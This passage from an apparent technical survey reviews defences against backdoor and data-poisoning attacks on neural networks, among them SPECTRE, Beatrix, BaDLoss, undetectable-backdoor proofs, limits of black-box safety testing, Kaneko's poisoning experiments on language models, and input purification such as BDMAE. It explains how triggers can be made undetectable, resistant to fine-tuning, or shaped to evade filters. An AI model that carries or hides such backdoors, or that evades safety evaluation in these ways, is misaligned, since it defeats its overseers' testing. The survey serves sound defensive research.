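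3. Whiten the data by computing *h̃* = Σ̂^(−1/2)(*h* − μ̂), where *h* holds the reduced activations of an image. The clean images now vary by about the same amount in every direction.
4. Score each image, and remove 1.5 times as many images as the expected number of poisoned ones.

The score is

τ = *h̃*ᵀ*Qh̃* / Tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp(α(Σ̃ − *I*) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

where Σ̃ is the covariance matrix of all the whitened images, including the poison, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction, and *I* is the identity matrix. Without poison, Σ̃ would be close to *I*. Poison adds variation in some directions, and *Q* gives those directions more weight. When α is 0, all directions count equally. When α is very large, only the direction of greatest variation counts. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. In three tests this left 0, 30 and 5 poisoned images in the dataset, compared with 3, 69 and 22 for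 equal weights and 118, 97 and 5 for a single direction.

SPECTRE also uses the average score to choose *k* and identify the target class, because the score tends to be highest where there is poison. It identified the right class in every experiment where the attack success rate was above 33%. It can then remove images from that class alone, whereas the spectral signatures defence removes images from every class.

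The robust estimate matters because poison increases the variation that an ordinary covariance matrix measures in the poison's direction, and whitening then shrinks the difference the defender is looking for. SPECTRE removed 124 of 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, compared with 51 when it used an ordinary covariance matrix and none when it skipped whitening. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) supports this with a mathematical example in which using an ordinary covariance matrix or skipping whitening leaves the share of poison at least as high as before.

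SPECTRE works without a trusted clean set, but it requires an estimate of the amount of poisoned data. Le and colleagues criticise spectral signatures for the same requirement. SPECTRE's theoretical guarantee also assumes that the clean activations follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) question that assumption in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*. In a model with sample-specific triggers, about 60% of the features failed a standard test for a Gaussian distribution. They also found that the clean and triggered groups became harder to tell apart by their averages, which is a problem for SCAn because it looks for two different centres.

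Their method, Beatrix, examines which features are active together. A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each feature. If *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are two such grids written as lists of numbers, the Gram matrix has the entry

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ*a*ⱼₖ

This entry is large when both features are active in the same places. Suppose two features both have the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) in a clean image, so their entry is 2. In a triggered image, only the second feature changes, to (0, 0, 1, 1), and the entry falls to 0. The second feature's average is still 0.5, so a method that compares averages would miss the change.

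Beatrix also computes versions of the matrix from activations raised to higher powers, which gives strong activations more weight. It learns the usual values for each class from clean images, then measures how far a new image departs from them. It identifies the target class with a statistical test that compares two groups without assuming any particular distribution.

Against sample-specific triggers, Beatrix achieved an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. Beatrix needs white-box access and a small trusted clean set. It mainly checks inputs as they reach a finished model, so it is used more like STRIP than like activation clustering. SCAn can also check inputs, but it needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable. Ma and colleagues point out that an intruder could pass an authentication system dozens of times before then.

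### When clean data is expensive

The clean sets that SCAn and Beatrix require are easy to collect for photographs of traffic signs but not for malware. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, explain that only experts can verify malware data, and that their analysis takes time. Many security classifiers also use decision trees, which have no activations to cluster. Earlier researchers had applied activation-based methods directly to the input features of malware, without success.

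Severi and colleagues' defence clusters only the examples labelled harmless. The attacker usually cannot change the labels and wants malware to pass as harmless, so the poison must be among these examples. The defence compares them using only the features that matter to the classifier, since an effective trigger has to use those features. Its density-based clustering forms a group wherever many points lie close together, without fixing the number of groups in advance. It then scores the groups repeatedly to isolate the suspicious ones.

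The clustering defence reduced attack success by up to 90%, with up to 5% of the data poisoned and no trusted clean set. By comparison, a method that retrains the model on clean data reduced the attack success rate on a network-traffic classifier from about 65% to 30% when the clean set was 5% as large as the training set. A clean set of 1% was not enough to stop the attack. The clustering relies on two assumptions specific to security data, so the defence would not transfer easily to images.

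### Several attacks at once

Data collected from the web may contain poison from more than one attacker. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) combined seven attacks in CIFAR-10 and six in the German traffic sign dataset, each with its own target class. Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of the first dataset and 10% of the second. The models learned all the backdoors to some degree and remained accurate on clean images. The table shows the average attack success rate after each defence and retraining.

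| Defence | CIFAR-10, one attack at a time | CIFAR-10, all together | Signs, one attack at a time | Signs, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

Spectral signatures did best on CIFAR-10 among the existing defences that left a usable model. One other defence had a lower average attack success rate, but it discarded so much data that the new model was no better than guessing. Spectral signatures reduced the success rate to below 4% for three of the seven attacks but left it above 90% for three others. On the traffic signs, they did not bring any attack's success rate below 38%.

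Class size may explain part of this difference. The traffic-sign dataset has about 900 images per class on average, and one of the attacks poisoned 2% of the dataset, or nearly 800 images. In a class of average size, almost half the images would then be poisoned, too many for the spectral score to separate from the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the same attack added 500 images to a class of 5,000. Alex and colleagues do not test this explanation. They also tuned the defences on CIFAR-10 and used the same settings for the signs, as a defender without poisoned examples would have to.

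The activation clustering results come from the silhouette test, which was already unreliable for telling poisoned classes from clean ones in the original 2018 experiments. Reclassification might have worked better against the six attacks with false labels.

Attacks can also strengthen one another. A single-pixel trigger worked on 1.0% of traffic signs on its own, but on 93.1% when all six attacks were present. Alex and colleagues suspect that another attack, which placed a patch in the same corner, had made the network sensitive to that area.

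Their own defence, BaDLoss, uses how the error on each image changes during training instead of activations. It adds 250 trusted images to the training set and records every image's error for 30 epochs. Some poisoned images are easier to learn than clean ones and others are harder, but in both cases their errors tend to change in an unusual way. BaDLoss compares each image with the 50 trusted images whose errors changed most similarly, removes the 40% of the dataset that differs most from its trusted matches, and trains a new model.

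Removing so much data lowered clean accuracy from 91.8% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.1% to 94.8% on the signs. One attack still succeeded 33.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, and another 49.3% on the signs. BaDLoss also reintroduces the need for a trusted clean set. Alex and colleagues warn that it may remove too many images from rare classes, and that an attacker who knows about the defence could design poison that behaves like ordinary data during training.

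### False alarms on clean data

A detector must also avoid flagging clean datasets, and silhouette scores are a poor guide to whether a dataset is clean. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found patterns that worked like triggers in models that nobody had poisoned. One patch covering 0.9% of the image made a downloaded model assign 93.8% of test photographs to the same wrong class.

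They then computed silhouette scores for 20 such models, using sets of clean images and sets that also contained images with these natural triggers. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. It is not surprising that activation clustering missed the natural triggers, because they rely on features that the network learned from ordinary data. The high scores of the clean sets are a more general problem, because a defender who treats a high score as evidence of poison would wrongly flag those sets.

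Tamang, whose 2026 tests of activation clustering and spectral signatures used chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, also combined the two methods. Each image receives the score

*g* = ½*ŝ* + ½*f*

where *ŝ* is the image's rank within its class by spectral score, from 0 to 1, and *f* is 1 if activation clustering flags the image and 0 otherwise. A flagged image always scores at least ½ and an unflagged one at most ½. The clustering result therefore takes priority, and the spectral score only orders the images within the flagged and unflagged groups.

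The table compares the methods at three poisoning rates. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset and share poisoned | Poison caught by clustering | AUROC, spectral score | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
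| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

The combined score improves on the spectral score wherever clustering works. The results do not show whether the combined score also improves on clustering alone, because Tamang measured clustering by the share of poisoned images it caught rather than by AUROC. All the poisoned images had false labels and a bright square in one corner, so the tests do not cover the faint, source-specific or clean-label attacks that defeated the older methods.

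Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. In one X-ray run, clustering caught all 235 poisoned images without a false alarm, while the stricter rule caught only 145. The target class had 1,449 images, so the 10% limit prevented the rule from flagging more than 145.

The stricter rule did not prevent false alarms either. In both runs where clustering flagged clean CIFAR-10 images, some of those images also met the stricter rule. Clustering flagged nothing on X-rays without poison.

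## From 2022: what can be proved about detecting and removing backdoors

Every detector described so far misses some kind of backdoor, and researchers have usually responded by building better detectors. In 2022 a group of cryptographers proved that this cannot always work, because some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. Two of them later helped show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it.

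### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by making a tiny change, such as changing the requested amount by a few pence. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy, but it also wants to know whether such a key exists.

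A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The definition has black-box and white-box versions, and in the white-box version the algorithm also receives the training data.

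The black-box result applies to any model. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of cryptography relies on it.

This definition concerns a defender who has the model but has never seen a triggered input. It does not by itself rule out a filter such as STRIP, which examines a triggered input when it arrives.

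The white-box results cover two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that stay fixed during training. One result assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other assumes that a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data is hard to find. In both cases, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The training set contains no poison, and spectral signatures or SPECTRE could find the backdoor only by solving one of these hard problems.

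Most networks in use do not fit this description. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof compares a model's weights with a known random distribution, which does not exist for an already trained network. Later researchers extended the result to arbitrary networks with a technique for scrambling programs, but the technique remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead strengthens the guarantee, with backdoors that no test can detect, however much computing power the defender has.

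Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but that gradient descent cannot change. Fine-tuning would therefore leave any backdoor in place. However, a defender with white-box access would probably become suspicious because all the gradients would be zero.

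### Triggers that look like ordinary features

A separate argument about finding poisoned training data needs no cryptography. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". Models trained on this data tended to classify other images as cats when they added a hat. The poisoned photographs have correct labels, and an unpoisoned dataset could also contain cats in hats.

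In models trained on the original ImageNet data, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can change the prediction to "tennis ball". The ball is a natural trigger, like those Tao and colleagues found in models nobody had poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They support this with strong examples rather than a theorem. A detector that flags every unusual feature affecting predictions would also flag real hats and tennis balls.

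Every defence therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Activation clustering assumes that poisoned and clean examples produce separable activations, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

To define strength, let *g*(*k*) be the average margin on images with a given feature when *k* images in the training set have that feature. The margin is the model's score for the image's assigned label minus its highest score for any other class. The strength of the feature is

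*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

which is the effect of adding one more image with the feature.

A successful attack must have a strong trigger, because the poisoned images have to raise the margin for the attacker's label from low to high. If 500 poisoned images raise it from −5 to 5, each adds 0.02 on average, so the trigger's strength must be at least 0.02 for some *k*. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

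The defender does not know which feature to measure. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10, and recorded the margins. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts each image's margin from which images were in the training set. Its weights estimate how much each training image helps the model learn the labels of the others. Poisoned images should help the model learn one another's labels, so the detector looks for a group whose members have large weights for each other.

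Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so the detector runs an approximate search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and scores each image by how often it appears in the results. The defender removes the 10% of images with the highest scores and trains a new model.

The table shows accuracy on triggered images in five of the eight tests. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier defence that assumes poisoned images do not help a model classify clean ones.

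| Attack and share poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Clean labels, distorted images, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean labels, undistorted images, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
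| Clean labels, undistorted images, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new detector kept accuracy on triggered images above 83% in all eight tests, but inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of them. The new detector's clear advantage was in the last row. The detector also reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption failed at first in one test with 5% poison. The networks trained on half of the dataset, which contained enough poisoned images for them to learn the trigger fully. Adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead. They found the problem by plotting the margins of the poisoned images, but a real defender would not know which images were poisoned. Also, few defenders could afford to train 100,000 models.

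### Averaging over noise

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare such removal to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper had already analysed one such method, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. Sarkar and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2020, with a majority vote. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove what averaging can guarantee for a model *h* that returns a number between −1 and 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value, and *h̃*(*x*) the average answer around *x*. For any two inputs *x* and *y*,

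|*h̃*(*x*) − *h̃*(*y*)| ≤ (*e*√2 / σ) ‖*x* − *y*‖

where *e*√2 is about 3.84. A trigger that changes the input only slightly compared with σ therefore cannot change the averaged answer much. This holds for every model, including one that an attacker designed.

Averaging also blurs the correct answers. If *d* is the number of input values, the second bound is

error(*h̃*) ≤ error(*h*) + 2*L*σ√*d*

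Here the error is the average distance from the true answer, and *L* is the most the true answer can change per unit of distance between inputs. The bound requires that the inputs are spread uniformly over some region and that the true answer changes gradually.

For images, the two bounds together guarantee very little. Suppose a trigger moves an image by a distance *n*, and the defender wants that move to change the answer by at most 0.5. The first bound requires σ to be at least 7.7*n*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at that σ the second bound allows an additional error of about 850*Ln*. This error stays below 0.1 only if the true answer changes by no more than about 0.0001 over the distance *n*.

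Actual results may be much better than the bound. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues cite experiments on adversarial examples (small changes that fool a model without a backdoor) suggesting that several ordinary networks remain accurate after averaging. A defender can check a network's accuracy after averaging with labelled test data. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the model, but it can be large. With the inequality they use, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 740 noisy copies, and to within 0.01 about 74,000.

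An attacker who knows σ can defeat the method with a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe another attack. Suppose a tax authority buys a model to screen returns for fraud, and the seller wants it to clear a particular person. The seller can make the model give the wrong answer for that person's return and for every similar one, so averaging over similar returns gives the same wrong answer. Overall accuracy hardly changes, because these returns are a tiny share of the total.

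### Correcting an answer without finding the backdoor

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model on random inputs from the whole range instead of inputs close to the original. They then compute the answer for the original input from the model's answers to the random ones. This works only if the true answers follow a known kind of rule, a property called random self-reducibility. The idea dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists used it to correct programs that gave wrong results on some inputs.

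The simplest case is a linear function with *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), which gives

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

*Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) uses the same formula. To correct a program *P* that should compute *f*, the defender picks a random *r* and returns *P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*).

For example, let the inputs be the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and let *f*(*x*) = 7*x* modulo 101, the remainder after dividing 7*x* by 101. The right answer for *x* = 20 is 39, because 140 − 101 = 39. An attacker has supplied a model that is wrong on 5 of the 101 inputs, including *x* = 20, for which it returns 0.

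The defender picks *r* = 50 and asks the model about 70 and 50. If both answers are right, they are 86 and 47, and their difference is 39. With *r* = 90, the first query is 110, which wraps round to 9. The answers are then 63 and 24, and their difference is again 39. The defender never uses the model's false answer for 20 and does not need to know that it is false.

The correction can fail only if one of the two answers is wrong. Every value of *r* is equally likely, so every value of *x* + *r* is equally likely too, whichever *x* the attacker chose. If the model is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, each query has a probability ε of hitting one of them. The two queries are not independent, but the chance that at least one is wrong is still at most the sum:

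P(wrong correction) ≤ 2ε

In the example this is 10/101, or about 10%. The defender can reduce it by repeating the correction with new random numbers and returning the most common result. With a 10% chance of error each time, most of the results are wrong in at most 2.8% of cases after three repetitions and 0.03% after eleven. In general, if ε is below one quarter, the chance of error after *s* repetitions is at most

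exp(−2*s*(½ − 2ε)²)

The correction needs only black-box access and no labelled data. But the bound depends on ε, so the defender has to check the model's accuracy on a random sample with ground-truth labels. For this check, the defender does not have to find the inputs on which the model is wrong.

Continuous inputs are harder to handle because they do not wrap round. If the valid range is 0 to 10 and *x* is 9, then *x* + *r* usually falls outside it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line through *x*, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the valid region. They fit a line through the model's outputs at these points and extend it to *x* to estimate the output there. They repeat this with new points and take the median of the estimates.

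Extending a line magnifies small errors. Suppose *f*(*x*) = 2*x* + 1 and the two points are 3 and 5. Correct answers of 7 and 11 give the correct value of 19 at *x* = 9. If the model returns 11.1 instead of 11, the result is 19.3, so an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 0.3.

With *n* input values, the basic method needs answers accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs to guarantee a result within δ. For 3,072 values and δ = 0.1, the error in those answers must be less than two millionths. A second version magnifies errors less, but it needs labelled samples and assumes that no attacker controls the noise in the true labels.

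They prove results for three classes of function:

- **Linear functions.** The number of queries does not depend on the number of input values, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least a proportional number of labelled examples.
- **Polynomials.** A polynomial of degree *d* needs *d* + 1 points on the line instead of two, and errors grow much faster as the degree rises.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These have yes-or-no inputs and are sums of a limited number of simple patterns, each with a substantial weight. They include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs.

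For Fourier-heavy functions, the method rebuilds the whole model. An accurate model must contain all the important patterns, even if it has a backdoor. The defender queries the model to find these patterns, then estimates their weights from new labelled data, so the attacker has almost no influence on the rebuilt model.

No one has shown that image classifiers belong to any of these classes. The proofs assume that the true labels are close to such a function and that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known region. No known formula gives the class of a photograph from the classes of other, random images. For example, if we add a picture of a stop sign to a random picture, pixel by pixel, we can't infer anything definite about the stop sign from the class of the result. Photographs are also far from uniformly distributed, since almost every random grid of pixels looks like noise.

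The guarantee is that the result will be nearly the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplies, and that it will be right for most ordinary inputs. It does not ensure perfect accuracy on triggered inputs, because the corrected model, like a model without a backdoor, can still be wrong about a particular input. Empirical purifiers, including those from 2023 onwards that need only queries, apply to photographs but have no comparable guarantee.

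### The 2026 lower bounds on testing by queries

In February 2026, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how much a tester can learn about a model's risk from queries alone. The model behaves safely unless the input carries a trigger. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs after release. If the tester draws *m* random test inputs, the average error in the estimated risk is at least

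(δ*L* / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the unsafe model or an otherwise identical safe one. Here *L* is the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in a million but in half of the inputs after release, and *L* is 1. The unsafe model's risk is then 0.5 higher than the safe one's. After 10,000 random tests, the bound on the error is still 0.12, because the tester has probably never seen the trigger. If the trigger appeared in one test input in a thousand instead, 2,996 random tests would be enough to find it with 95% probability.

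Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. If the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, this flexibility does not help, and the bound is

(ε*L* / 4)(1 − *m*ε)

If one input in a million is a trigger and the tester makes 10,000 queries, the bound is only 0.00000025. It is so small because triggers in this construction are, on average, as rare after release as they are in testing. For triggers to be rare in testing but common after release, the proof needs a cryptographic assumption and a tester who cannot compute the secret function that defines the trigger.

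Activation clustering appears in a table of defences that such constructions are supposed to defeat. Srivastava notes that the method assumes separable activations, and argues that triggers scattered uniformly over the inputs would form no cluster. This does not follow, because the model has to recognise the trigger to change its answer, so inputs scattered at random can still produce similar activations. The paper includes no experiment or proof on this point.

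The lower bounds do not apply to activation clustering, because it reads the model's activations instead of relying on queries. Srivastava shows that access to the model's internals can avoid the problem if the tester has a probe that recognises the model's triggered state. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggered and ordinary inputs, about 62,000 samples from testing and another 62,000 from actual use are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% probability.

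### Worst cases and ordinary poisoning

These impossibility results concern models designed to be as hard to test as possible. Srivastava states that the lower bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Most of the attacks in earlier sections poison training data, and Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that many of them cannot have the same kind of protection.

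The proof covers attacks in which the secret trigger rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, the training procedure has learned to recognise the trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples, some with triggers and some without, can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way. The argument does not apply to the constructions by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, because they alter the model or the random numbers used in training.

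Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%.

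In the hard version, the rule depended on all 16 numbers, multiplied by secret weights. The attackers' models were right on 82% to 87% of the examples they had trained on, but on new examples both sides were close to 50%, the accuracy of guessing. The attackers' models had memorised examples without learning the rule, so the backdoor did not work.

The proof does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key, and it concerns learning the trigger rule rather than discovering that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender has representative triggered examples, correctly labelled by whether they activate the backdoor. Neither activation clustering nor Februus needs such examples.

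A defender may be able to generate such examples from the model. Kaneko used an existing method that searches for likely triggers, then labelled the results by whether they activated the backdoor. This worked as well as true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two specific strings of text. With three to eight strings, all of which had to be present, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed even when the defender had 10,000 examples.

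## From 2023: cleaning inputs with only queries to the model

Februus could return the right class for a triggered image, but it needed gradients to find the trigger and a separately trained generator for each kind of image. By 2023, anyone could download generators trained on large collections of photographs that could fill gaps, remove noise or sharpen blurred images. A customer of an online service can run one on their own computer to clean each image before sending it, and needs only a hard label in return. But the customer must trust the downloaded generator, because a compromised one could leave triggers in place or add new ones.

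### Finding the trigger by repainting patches

Sun and colleagues compared BDMAE, short for "blind defense with masked autoencoder", with Februus. The BDMAE defense is blind because the defender does not know whether the model has a backdoor or whether the image carries a trigger.

A masked autoencoder is a network trained to restore images with most of their content missing. Sun and colleagues used one that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. The network divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, and can usually recover the content when 75% of them, or 147 of 196, are missing. A random mask can therefore often cover a small trigger and still leave enough of the image for the network to restore its content. The network is unlikely to recreate the trigger, because nothing in the remaining patches suggests it.

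BDMAE restores each image with 25 random masks, in five rounds of five, and gives every patch two scores. The image-based score measures how much the restoration differs from the original. In each round, BDMAE merges the restored parts of the five images into one picture that contains no original pixels. It then compares this picture with the original using the structural similarity index, or SSIM. For two small windows at the same position in the two pictures,

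SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + *a*)(2σ₁₂ + *b*) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + *a*)(σ₁² + σ₂² + *b*))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the windows' average pixel values, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and *a* and *b* small constants. Identical windows have an SSIM of 1. A patch's score is 1 minus the SSIM, averaged over the five rounds, so it should be high over a trigger that the network did not restore.

A patch's label-based score is the fraction of the 25 masks that both cover the patch and change the predicted class. If a trigger fits inside one patch and the class changes whenever a mask covers it, that patch scores about 0.75. Each of those masks also covers about three quarters of the other patches, so an average clean patch scores about 0.56. By chance, around 20 of the 195 clean patches would score within 0.08 of the trigger patch.

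Because the scores are noisy, BDMAE refines each of them in ten steps. It takes the highest-scoring patches as candidates and covers half of them, favouring those with high scores and those next to patches it has already chosen, since most triggers are connected shapes. It then restores the image and queries the model. If the predicted class changes, the covered candidates gain 0.05 and the others lose 0.05, and if the class stays the same, the adjustments are reversed.

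BDMAE then averages the two scores and replaces the patches above a threshold. Since no single threshold suits every kind of image, it uses five, from 0.6 down to 0.4, and merges the five restorations. It raises all the thresholds if more than a quarter of the patches would otherwise count as suspicious. The model's prediction for the merged image is the final answer.

With these settings, each image takes 47 queries: one for the original, 25 for the random masks, 20 for the refinement and one for the result. NEO tried up to 400 positions for its covering square.

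### How BDMAE compares with simpler defences

On small images, BDMAE removed most triggers and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Sun and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, using trigger patches one to three pixels wide. With the larger of two autoencoders, accuracy on triggered images was 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on the signs. Clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.5% to 98.4% on the signs.

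The table shows results for larger images. The faces come from VGGFace2, and ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. PatchCleanser, a defence against adversarial patches, covers parts of the image with rectangles in two rounds and looks for a position where the second rectangle no longer affects the prediction. Sun and colleagues also tested a modified version that takes a majority vote when the predictions disagree.

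| Defence | Faces: clean accuracy / accuracy on triggered inputs | ImageNet100: clean accuracy / accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% / 0.0% | 82.3% / 0.2% |
| Strong blurring | 95.2% / 10.4% | 76.0% / 51.6% |
| ShrinkPad, strong setting | 88.3% / 54.4% | 77.2% / 58.6% |
| PatchCleanser | 93.0% / 43.0% | 78.9% / 43.4% |
| PatchCleanser, modified | 50.7% / 94.7% | 52.1% / 78.0% |
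| Februus with Grad-CAM++ | 63.1% / 89.4% | not tested |
| BDMAE, larger autoencoder | 92.9% / 91.8% | 69.5% / 73.9% |

The modified PatchCleanser classified more triggered images correctly than BDMAE did, but it misclassified about half of the clean ones. A strong blur worked almost as well as BDMAE on traffic signs but did little on faces, and it cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 63.6%. Stronger transformations sometimes gave less protection. When Sun and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images more, the average attack success rate against ShrinkPad rose from 45.0% to 57.9%.

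DiffPure adds noise to the whole image and rebuilds it with another kind of generator. It was so slow that they ran it on only 500 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded about 16% of the time with DiffPure, compared with less than 1% with BDMAE. DiffPure also changed people's expressions and features.

BDMAE's weakest result is a drop of 12.8 percentage points in clean accuracy on ImageNet100. Accuracy fell by about as much in models without a backdoor, from 82.7% to 69.8%, so the backdoor is not the cause. Restored photographs differ from the originals in many fine details, so clean patches receive high image-based scores and BDMAE repaints them. With a 3 × 3 trigger, using only the label-based score raised clean accuracy from 69.5% to 73.4%.

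The image-based score is still useful for larger triggers. A random mask covers all of a four-patch trigger about 32% of the time and all of a nine-patch trigger about 7% of the time. When part of the trigger is left uncovered and still activates the backdoor, the predicted class does not change and the label-based score misses the trigger.

Sample-specific curves were harder to remove than fixed patches. Attacks using them still succeeded 10.5% to 13.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 21.4% to 27.4% on traffic signs, depending on the autoencoder. Against a faint patch of noise on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ShrinkPad restored 83.3% of triggered images and BDMAE at most 73.1%.

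Sun and colleagues designed BDMAE for local triggers, and later tests confirm that it does not work reliably on other kinds. When Yu and colleagues blended a faint *Hello Kitty* over CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time after BDMAE had processed them. An attack that slightly warped the whole image succeeded 57.3% of the time. BDMAE's outputs still had the best similarity scores in most of Yu and colleagues' tests. Those scores compare the output with the input, including its trigger, so a defence can score well by leaving the trigger in place.

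### Rebuilding the whole image

When a trigger covers the whole image, the defender can't replace a few patches and keep the rest. ZIP (zero-shot image purification), from 2023, and SampDetox, from 2024, instead rebuild the whole image with a diffusion model. Neither uses the protected model's predictions to clean the image, so they query the model only once, on the cleaned image.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, it receives images with different amounts of noise:

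*x*ₜ = √*ā*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *ā*ₜ) · *z*

Here *x*₀ is the original image, *z* is random noise, and *ā*ₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step *t* increases. The network learns to estimate *z*, so it can turn a noisy image back into a natural-looking one by removing a little noise at each step. A defender can add enough noise to disrupt a trigger, then use the network to remove the noise. The network should restore ordinary content more readily than a pattern absent from its training images.

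ZIP first degrades the image, for example by blurring it. The diffusion model then generates a detailed image, using the blurred one as a guide. The blur is meant to destroy the trigger but keep enough of the shapes and colours for the diffusion model to reconstruct the object.

SampDetox matches the strength of the noise to the visibility of the trigger. Weak noise is often enough to disable a faint trigger, but a conspicuous patch needs strong noise, which would ruin the rest of the picture if applied everywhere. SampDetox first adds weak noise, equivalent to 20 diffusion steps, to the whole image and then removes it. It compares the result with the original using SSIM, and applies noise equivalent to 120 steps where the difference suggests a conspicuous trigger.

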